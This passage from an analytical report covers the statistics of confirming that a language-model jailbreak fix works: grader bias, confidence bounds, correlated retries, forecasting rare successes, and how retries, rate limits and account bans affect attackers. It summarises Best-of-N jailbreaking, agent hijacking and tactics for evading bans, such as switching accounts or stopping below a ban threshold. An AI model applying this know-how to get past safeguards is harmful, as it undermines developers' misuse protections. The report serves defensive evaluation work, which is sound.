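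Extra tries make false successes more likely, as Beyer and colleagues point out. With a 1% false-success rate and 100 tries per prompt, a grader whose errors are independent will wrongly mark 63% of prompts as broken even if the fix is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect when they sent 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. The share of requests judged to have worked at least once was 100% by keyword search, 80% by a classifier, 50% by a language model, and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading.

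Graders' errors also depend on how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues ran two common graders on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety graders and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several graders reduced this effect but did not remove it. Retraining a model to fix a jailbreak can change its style, and if the model apologised more but gave the same help, some graders might record an improvement.

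Researchers still disagree about how reliable graders are overall. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword search overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT was off by only 0.01. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), however, found that four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. It compared their verdicts with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack.

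That result comes from an unusually hard sample. It contained only replies that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, so it left out most of the plain refusals that fill an ordinary test. Graders probably do much better on those. But the retest of a good fix will consist mostly of refusals and a few doubtful replies, and whether the fix passes depends on the doubtful ones. Human readers should check them against a written criterion. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, counted a reply as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A tester who wanted only working instructions to count would have labelled some replies differently.

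### How the June 2026 study confirmed its successes

Franco graded replies in two stages. During each attack, one model scored the replies, and those scores guided the attack's next step. Afterwards, a panel of five models from five companies graded every apparent success. An attempt counted as a confirmed jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the reply as harmful. The current version of the study uses this panel for all three Claude models. The panel replaced an earlier one with three models, one of which had accepted nearly every apparent success.

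The second stage removed many apparent successes. Only 15.5% passed it for one attack on Opus 4.8, and 59.9% passed for the strongest attack on Fable 5. The panel's members also disagreed a good deal. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 20.0% of the 6,840 apparent successes harmful, while the other four models each judged between 58% and 67% harmful.

Franco kept every vote, so it is possible to see how the results depend on the rule. These are the success rates for the two attacks that all three models faced, with 15,652 attempts on each model:

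| Graders who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (the study's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate no matter how many of the five graders must agree that an attempt succeeded, but the rate itself depends on that number. If a regulator had set a limit of 1%, the same Fable 5 replies would pass only if all five graders had to agree. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model, which may account for some of its higher rate.

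The success rate also depends on how empty replies are counted. Fable 5 returned no text in 44% of these attempts, and the study counts those as failures for the attacker. Leaving them out raises the success rate of the strongest attack on Fable 5 from 5.02% to 9.74%, almost the same as the 10.13% for Opus 4.8. The lower figure is the right one for judging the safeguards as a whole, since an attacker gets nothing from an empty reply. The higher figure shows how often the attack works when the model answers, which would matter if a later update made Fable 5 answer more often.

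The confirmed rates probably miss some successes, because the panel saw only replies that the first grader had flagged. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human judgement on a large scale. The panel judged whether replies were harmful without running code or comparing the answers with what weaker tools could produce. The study used general-purpose attacks on a wide range of goals, so its figures neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's claim that it blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time.

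## What repeated tests can show about a rare success

Once a tester and a developer agree on what counts as a success, checking a fix becomes a statistical problem. They have to use the number of successes in a given number of attempts to estimate the residual success rate, which is the attack's true success rate after the fix.

The attack worked one time in ten before the fix, then failed twenty times in a row after it. If the fix did nothing, each attempt would still fail with probability 0.9, so all twenty would fail with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A single retest is much weaker evidence, since a useless fix would pass it 90% of the time.

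In a better test, the developer and whoever is checking the fix first agree on the highest residual rate they will accept, say 1%. They then calculate how often a fix with a residual rate just above that limit would produce results at least as good as the ones they got. If it would do so less than 5% of the time, they can say with 95% confidence that the residual rate is below 1%.

### When every attempt fails

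If the residual rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound is the highest rate that is still compatible with the results, which here means the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After twenty failed attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 13.9%, so the test can't rule out the original 10% rate. Getting the bound under 1% takes 299 attempts without a success.

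The bound is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" known to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons who report a complication rate of zero use it for samples of more than 30 patients.

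| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Each extra nine in a claim requires about ten times as many attempts. A developer can support "over 99%" with 299 attempts if the jailbreak fails every time, but "over 99.9%" takes 2,995 such failures.

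The result also depends on whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. The formula above is one-sided, because the only question is whether the rate is too high. Many researchers report two-sided 95% intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses the two-sided Wilson interval for its success rates. With no successes in 300 attempts, the one-sided bound is 0.99%, while the upper end of the Wilson interval is 1.26%. The same fix would pass a 1% limit under the first method but fail under the second, so the parties have to choose the method before the test. They should also avoid the textbook formula that adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. When every attempt fails, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

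The probability that a fix worked depends on how likely it was to work before testing, as well as on the test results. A 95% confidence bound of 1% therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the residual rate is below 1%. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and that half of all patches do nothing to it while the other half cut its success rate to 0.1%. If the attack fails twenty times in a row after a patch, there is still an 11% chance that the patch does nothing. If nine patches in ten do nothing, the same test result leaves a 53% chance.

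*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include this kind of background knowledge when an event hasn't occurred yet. It warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can cause problems in later calculations, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for a developer deciding privately whether a patch is ready. It is harder to follow when a developer and a regulator disagree, because they will probably start from different estimates of how often such patches work. The confidence bound avoids this problem because it depends only on the test.

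### Allowing for a few successes

A rule that allows no successes will reject many good fixes. If a fix cuts the attack's success rate to 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, the attack still has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts.

The alternative is to run more attempts and tolerate a few successes. With $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

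$$\sum_{i=0}^{s}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of $s$ or fewer successes. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 473 attempts if at most one succeeds, and 628 if at most two succeed.

The sample size can matter more than the observed block rate. Suppose the safeguards block 298 of 300 attempts. The observed block rate is 99.3%, but the upper bound on the attack's residual success rate is about 2.1%, which is over the limit. If they block 2,980 of 3,000, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is 0.97%, just under the limit.

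*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) limits both kinds of error when testing whether a jailbreak works on a large share of requests. It uses the smallest sample that keeps the false-accept rate (the chance of confirming a jailbreak that falls short) below a set maximum and the power (the chance of confirming one that is good enough) above a set minimum. The same approach works for a fix, where the goal is instead to show that the attack rarely succeeds. The table gives the chance that a fix passes under each of four rules for showing that the attack's success rate is below 1%.

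| Attempts | Successes allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 20 | nearly 100% | 92% | 3% |

All four rules protect the public about equally well against a fix that leaves the rate at 1%, but they differ in how often they fail a fix that meets the limit. A fix that leaves a rate of 0.5% meets the limit comfortably, but would fail the shortest test nearly four times out of five. Developers who expect a result near the limit therefore have a good reason to choose a longer test.

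### Measuring the rate before the fix

A clean retest is evidence of a fix only if the attack used to work under the same conditions. Suppose researchers found a bypass in a company's chat app, and a tester later runs 299 clean attempts through the programming interface. The attack may never have worked there. The tester can check by running the same attempts on the old version, where the attack should succeed at least once. The prompts, settings, number of tries and grader all have to match. If the developer can still run the old version privately, it's best to alternate attempts between the two versions, so that a busy server or a changed web page affects both.

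The success rate in the original bug report is usually a poor baseline, because people looking for a bypass tend to stop when the attack works, which inflates the rate. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and many researchers each repeat the attack until it first succeeds, then report one success out of the number of tries. Their reported rates will average about 16%. Retesting would then give a rate of about 5%, which would look like a two-thirds drop even if nothing had been fixed.

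Even with matching conditions, small samples can mislead. Suppose the attack succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts before the fix and in none of 20 afterwards. If the fix did nothing, the two successes were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 attempts, and the chance that both fell in the first batch is

$$\frac{20}{40}\times\frac{19}{39} \approx 24\%$$

This calculation, Fisher's exact test, gives a probability below 0.1% for 10 successes in 100 attempts before the fix and none in 100 after, which is strong evidence that the rate fell. Developers often skip this step. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) observes that companies routinely highlight the best score in a comparison without necessarily checking whether the difference is statistically significant.

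When the tester tries the same prompts once on each version, it helps to compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose 20 of 200 prompts work only on the old version and 3 work only on the new one. Only these 23 prompts help tell the versions apart, because the rest have the same result on both. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of the 23 would be as likely to work only on the old version as only on the new one, and a split at least this favourable to the new version would occur about once in 4,000 tests. The three prompts that work only on the new version are worth running several more times each, because they may be chance successes or the retraining may have created a new weakness.

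Evidence that an attack's success rate fell doesn't establish that the rate is low enough. An attack that goes from 50 successes in 100 attempts to 5 in 100 has clearly become less reliable, but its observed 5% success rate is still above a 1% limit.

To say how large the drop was, the tester needs a lower bound on the old rate and an upper bound on the new one. If the attack succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts before the fix, the old rate was at least 5.5% at 95% confidence. If it then failed in all 299 attempts after the fix, the new rate is at most 1%, also at 95% confidence. Together, these bounds show that the fix cut the rate by a factor of at least 5.5, but with only about 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong.

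Upper bounds are also a poor way to rank fixes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three for one option and an ordinary estimate for another can lead to incoherent conclusions. Suppose one patch lets through none of 100 attempts and another lets through 20 of 1,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% for the first patch, while the observed rate for the second is 2%. The second patch looks better only because its figure is an ordinary estimate rather than an upper bound.

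### Repeated runs of the same prompt

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one prompt tend to give similar results. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, $\rho$. If prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the average over all prompts is $\bar p$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the } p_i}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

The correlation is 0 when every prompt works 5% of the time, and 1 when five prompts in a hundred always work and the rest never do. With $k$ prompts and $m$ runs of each, the whole test is worth roughly this many independent attempts:

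$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten prompts with 100 runs each make 1,000 attempts. With a correlation of only 0.05, they are worth about 168. If all of them fail, the upper bound is about 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent attempts. More reruns hardly help, because with this correlation ten prompts can never be worth more than 200 independent attempts, however often the tester runs them. New prompts help much more:

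| Prompts | Runs of each | Total attempts | Worth in independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 168 |
| 18 | 100 | 1,800 | 303 |
| 44 | 10 | 440 | 303 |
| 299 | 1 | 299 | 299 |

The tests in the last three rows can all support a 1% limit, but the one with 18 prompts needs six times as many attempts as the one with 299. Writing 299 different versions of an attack takes more work than rerunning a smaller set, so a tester might reasonably choose a test like the one in the third row, which also shows how consistent each prompt is.

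The formula is only a rough guide when successes are very rare, and it needs an estimate of the correlation, which a retest in which every attempt fails can't provide. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, describes a related problem in its own statistics. Its software estimates uncertainty by resampling groups of related results, so the interval shrinks to a single point when all the groups have identical results. The report notes that this is not evidence of zero uncertainty. The best available estimate of the correlation probably comes from the test of the old version, but the fix may have changed the correlation. A classifier that blocks most versions of an attack completely and misses a few would raise it.

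Like Franco's study, *Cortex* counts a whole series of adjusted prompts as one attempt, so 299 attempts means 299 complete series rather than 299 messages.

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published guidance on this problem, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. Estimates of the second are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen. For a jailbreak, the corresponding quantities are the success rates of the tested prompts and of the attack in general.

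Running a few prompts many times can show that those prompts rarely work without showing that other versions of the attack rarely work. If ten randomly chosen prompts each fail on all 1,000 runs, their average success rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But if every version of the attack either always works or never does, the repeated runs add nothing to the first run of each prompt, and up to 26% of the other versions could still work, at the same confidence level.

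Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The usual calculation averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives valid intervals for the broader kind of accuracy. The intervals are wider than necessary for the narrower kind. Running each question several times can reduce their width. A statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question can also do this, but it requires more assumptions.

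The guidance would help a tester decide whether to add new prompts or rerun existing ones. But it concerns benchmark scores, and the two sets of tasks in the summary's example have average scores of about 83%. A jailbreak fix should bring the attack's success rate close to zero, which may leave too few successes to fit such a model. The broader estimate also covers only prompts similar to those in the test, and an attacker can use different ones.

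### Correcting for the grader

Testers can correct a measured rate for the grader's errors if they know $t$, the share of real successes it catches, and $f$, the share of failures it wrongly flags. The true rate $\alpha$ is then

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{t-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for language models that grade other models' answers.

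In the simplest case, people have read all the flagged replies and thrown out the false successes, so $f$ is zero. If the grader catches 80% of real successes, a bound of 1% on the measured rate becomes a bound of 1% ÷ 0.8 = 1.25% on the true rate. The tester would need 373 clean attempts instead of 299 to get the bound on the true rate back under 1%.

The 80% is an estimate. If the grader caught 80 of 100 known successes, its true catch rate could be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound to about 1.4%. Lee and colleagues' method includes this second source of uncertainty. In one of their examples, the grader correctly classifies 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the incorrect ones, and it takes about 200 human-labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough for comparing chatbots, but it's far too wide for testing a 1% limit.

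The correction becomes unstable when most recorded successes are false. In the earlier example, a grader that caught 90% of successes and wrongly flagged 2% of failures turned a true rate of 0.5% into a measured 2.44%. If it wrongly flagged 1.5% of failures instead, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of 1.1%, and the fix would no longer meet the limit. If it wrongly flagged 2.5%, the corrected rate would be negative. An error of half a percentage point in $f$ can therefore change whether the fix meets the limit, so testers who use the formula still need to read the flagged replies.

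Correcting for a grader's errors can also bias a before-and-after comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when researchers measure those errors on one set of labelled answers and then use them to correct the scores of two models. If the grader behaves differently on the two models, the correction introduces a bias, which can become severe when the grader is weak. The formula divides by $t-f$, so it magnifies any mismatch more when those two shares are closer together.

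The tester should therefore label replies from both the old and the new version. But a good fix leaves almost no successful attacks to label. If the fix is an added classifier, the tester could switch the classifier off, collect harmful replies from the new model, and count how many the grader detects.

A poor grader that finds nothing is especially misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined automated grading of AI agents that handle transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and in one test it flagged nothing. The study concludes that a rate near zero from such a grader gives almost no information about the true rate. If a tester knew that the grader caught exactly 20% of successful jailbreaks, 299 clean attempts would still give an upper bound of 5% on the true success rate. Usually the tester doesn't know the catch rate that precisely, and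 for a new type of attack may not know it at all.

### Stopping early and testing again

The bounds are valid only if the tester chose the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a developer plans to stop and accept the fix if none of the first 299 attempts succeeds. Otherwise, the developer continues to 473 attempts and allows one success in total, and if the fix fails that test too, continues to 628 and allows two. Each rule on its own passes a fix with a 1% residual rate about 5% of the time. Together they pass it 9.3% of the time, because the developer has three chances to accept it.

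Testers can look at the results early if they plan for it, for example by dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the looks. With three looks, each gets 1.67%, and the first requires 408 clean attempts instead of 299.

Retesting after every tweak causes a similar problem. If a developer tries ten patches for the attack that works one time in ten, none has any effect, and each gets twenty attempts, there is a 73% chance that at least one patch will pass with no successful attacks. The longer test reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. If ten patches all leave a rate of 1% and each gets 299 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. When a developer reports only the final test, readers can't see how many patches were tried and may mistake a chance pass for evidence that the patch works.

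These figures apply when each round produces new random results. Reusing the same prompts makes the tests even less reliable, because the developer will adjust the classifier until it blocks the ones that still get through.

*Best Practice* (2026), a document on adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities, calls a version of this mistake one of the most common and consequential in its field. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union. The document recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final set until the tuning is done. The document also considers it best practice for testers to preregister their experiments, which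 means writing them down and approving them before starting.

A team fixing a jailbreak could use all of this but would need to change the percentages. If the final test uses 299 different prompts and these make up 20% to 30% of the total, the team would have to write about 1,000 to 1,500 prompts. The Network notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. If the patch fails the final test, the team also needs a fresh set of prompts for the next attempt, because the old set has become part of the tuning data.

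No official guidance yet covers this kind of test directly. The Network's document excludes safeguard testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks, and said that guidelines for other types of evaluation would follow. The draft came from CAISI, the centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

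### Estimating rates too low to observe

Counting successes becomes impractical when the limit on an attack's success rate is very low. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts with no successes. Researchers have tried to get around this by measuring more than whether each attempt succeeded.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a model's token probabilities to calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a particular harmful sentence, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the sentence. A developer can therefore calculate that a prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the sentence without running the prompt a billion times.

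One method uses the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred prompts to forecast the highest one among many thousands. It converts each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and keeps the ten highest. Plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, these scores tend to lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

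In an invented example, the best prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the best in a thousand has $10^{-4}$, so a tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from -6 to -4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent by a third, to about -2.7 for the best prompt in 10,000 and -1.8 for the best in 100,000. The forecast is that the best of 100,000 prompts would work about 1.7% of the time, even though the best one in the test worked only once in 10,000 tries.

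Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They ran the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models.

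The forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so much larger that the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. Underestimating the risk could let a bad fix pass, and the simpler method did so in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

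Most of these tests tracked one specific harmful sentence, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a key ingredient. They forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

If a retest after a fix produces no successes in 299 attempts, a tester can't tell whether the best prompts now work once in a thousand tries or once in a billion. The elicitation probabilities could show the difference, but the calculation requires the model's internal probabilities, which outside testers often can't see. It also covers only the model's own answers, so a developer who fixed the bypass with a separate classifier would have to work out the classifier's effect some other way.

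A second method uses only counts of successes, so an outside tester could apply it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many requests will yield at least one harmful answer if the attacker gets $N$ tries at each, based on a test with a smaller number of tries, $n$. They assume that the success rates of the individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, $a$, controls how quickly the attack improves with more tries:

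$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

For example, if the attack succeeds on 30% of requests within 100 tries and $a$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 72%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. The baseline method was off by 12.04 points.

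This works best for attacks that still succeed fairly often, because the tester estimates $a$ from how the successes are spread across requests and can't do so when a retest has none. The result applies only to the attack, model, grader and set of requests tested.

Jones and colleagues similarly assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the model will face in use. They studied attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real ones may change their prompts in response to the model. They checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so a developer who extrapolates from a thousand prompts to a billion is relying on a pattern nobody has tested at that scale.

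## What a low success rate is worth to someone who can retry

Suppose a bypass still works on 1% of attempts after a fix. An attacker who tries once will almost certainly fail, but most attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the success rate per attempt. At 1%, that chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 63% after 100. At 0.1%, it takes 693 attempts to reach 50%. A simple program can send that many requests, so the risk depends on what other obstacles the attacker faces.

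### When the average rate misleads

The formula requires the success rate for the attacker's own goal, but testers usually report an average over many goals. Suppose an attack works on 10% of tries for ten goals out of a hundred and never works for the other ninety. The average is 1%, and putting that into the formula gives a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 tries. The actual chance is 99.9% for each of the ten vulnerable goals and zero for the rest, so someone who picks a goal at random and tries it 69 times has about a 10% chance of success.

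The same thing happens more gradually when the goals' success rates differ by degree. In the next example, a third of the goals have a success rate of 10% per try, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%, for an average of 3.7%.

| Tries per goal | Share of goals that succeed at least once | Formula applied to the 3.7% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 58% | 98% |
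| 1,000 | 88% | nearly 100% |

The easy goals fall quickly, and after that the attacker is mostly working on hard ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests improved much more slowly, roughly following a power law:

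$$-\log(\text{ASR}_N)\approx aN^{-b}$$

The average success rate over repeated attempts provably follows a power law only if enough requests have single-attempt success rates very close to zero. One small Llama model had no such group of requests. Every request eventually worked on it, and its average rose faster than a power law.

Having an attack's successes concentrated in a few cases protects the model from retries only if those cases are particular goals rather than particular wordings. If one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, an attacker who tries a new wording each time still has about a 1% chance per try, and can reuse the working one after finding it.

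### What repeated attempts achieved in tests

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, tested how repeated attempts affect the success of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacks tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% with 25.

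If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, 25 tries would almost certainly have produced a success. A fifth of the cases still failed, so some must have had a very low chance per try. CAISI also warned against ignoring a task just because its success rate is low, since stealing a user's files does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

The best-known study of repeated jailbreak attempts is *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). It used a program that randomly changed and resent each of 159 harmful requests until the model gave a harmful answer or the program had tried 10,000 times. People then checked the apparent successes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. The automated attack succeeded on 41% within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000.

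Altering the wording of a request helped more than repeating it. On GPT-4o, 500 altered versions succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times as many as 500 repeats of the original wording. But few of the successful versions worked reliably. When Hughes and colleagues reran them at temperature 1, they worked 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model tended to be hard on others, which suggests that models across the industry are better guarded against some goals than others.

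Repeated tries help an attacker only if they are "genuinely different attempts", so *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses they produced.

In tests by Feng and colleagues against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started with a lower success rate than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth try. They also measured the number of tries needed to succeed on 95% of requests, which was 223, 320 and 484 in three combinations of attack, model and grader.

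Researchers disagree about what happens at much larger numbers of tries. Extending a power law through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results at 100 and 10,000 tries gives a success rate of about 88% at 100,000. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent $b$ changes as the number of tries grows. It rises in his model, so a power law fitted to a short test would underestimate a very persistent attacker. This may be why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best.

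Biroli fitted his model to tests with up to 100 variations per request and used it to predict results at 10,000 variations. He tested only small open models, mostly with an attack that requires access to the model's internals. The fitted model also doesn't cover attackers who revise their prompts after seeing each reply.

All these studies tested weaker models, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to Fable 5, where Franco found that fixed disguises almost never worked. Nobody was trying to ban the attackers in these studies either, an advantage that a real attacker may not have.

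### What limits the number of tries

The price of retrying does little to limit attackers. A run of 100 tries on GPT-4o cost Hughes and colleagues $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. The expected cost of a success is inversely proportional to the success rate per try, so an attack that costs $9 per success at 1% would cost $900 at 0.01%. That might deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group.

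Rate limits slow an attacker down, but a general limit must allow for programmers who legitimately send hundreds of requests a day. A limit on blocked requests can be tighter. An attack that works 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, which takes a week if an account is allowed only ten blocked requests a day. The delay is useful mainly because it gives the developer time to notice the attack.

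An unreliable attack is easier to notice because the attacker leaves many similar failed attempts. Anthropic has described using classifiers and automated analysis of large numbers of conversations to find misuse and ban the accounts responsible. A ban after the first success could still stop an attacker who needs continued access, but it makes little difference to someone who needed one answer and has already copied it.

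Bans can do more if they come before the success. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a probability $b$ of a ban. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability $p$, gets banned with probability $(1-p)b$, or carries on. The chance that the success comes first is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}$$

With a 1% success rate and a 5% chance of a ban, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.0595, or about 17%. Without bans, the same attacker would succeed eventually. The 5% is an invented figure, but it is useful for comparing success rates:

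| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success before a ban | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 1 |
| 1% | 17% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 35 |

A developer couldn't simply ban people at random after blocked requests, because honest users get blocked too, and Fable 5's safety margin makes this worse. A programmer with ten harmless requests blocked would have a 40% chance of losing the account. A fairer rule might ban an account at its twentieth similar blocked request. The attacker's chance would be about the same, at 18%, and the programmer would keep the account. But an attacker who worked out the rule could stop at nineteen blocked requests and switch accounts.

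The obvious way around a ban is to open a new account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. Resellers supplied the access and replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, far more than the four in the table.

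Those companies were well funded, and many of their requests looked innocent individually, whereas a series of blocked hacking requests is more conspicuous. Anthropic also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing across some of the accounts, and has since tightened verification for the types of account that resellers exploited most. If a developer can link an attacker's accounts and close them together, having 35 accounts may be little more useful than having one.

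An attacker could avoid bans by practising on a weak, unmonitored model, but may still need many attempts on the strong one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that hijacking attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was not true.

Testers can assess these limits together by measuring how much time an attacker needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes giving testers a version of the system with safeguards similar to the real ones, including account bans, and recording how many harmful requests they fulfil over time. The result then includes the time lost to failed attempts and new accounts.

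Finally, the attacker has to recognise a good answer. Suppose 1% of attempts give a correct answer and another 4% give a wrong one that looks just as convincing. Only one in five of the convincing answers is then correct. An attacker who wants an exploit can run each one on a test machine and waste almost no time or money on the wrong ones, but a wrong laboratory procedure could waste weeks of work and expensive materials. Anthropic's draft severity scale lowers a jailbreak's score for capability gain if the attacker needs expertise to tell which outputs are effective.

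### Tasks with several steps

An unreliable bypass looks much weaker when the attacker needs it to work repeatedly. If a task has five steps and the bypass works 10% of the time at each, the chance of getting through all five on the first try is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000.

That figure assumes the attacker never retries. If a failure at any step sends the attacker back to the beginning, finishing takes an average of 111,110 attempts. If the attacker can keep each result and retry only the failed step, the average is 50, or ten per step.

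Whether the protection survives retries therefore depends on the task. An attacker writing a program in stages can save each working part, open a new conversation and carry on from there. Someone breaking into a live network may not get a second try, because a failed step can alert the defenders or crash the target. Steps that nobody can check separately are also hard to retry. If a task has five such steps, half the answers that look right are wrong, and the attacker finds out only at the end, all five answers will be right about 3% of the time.

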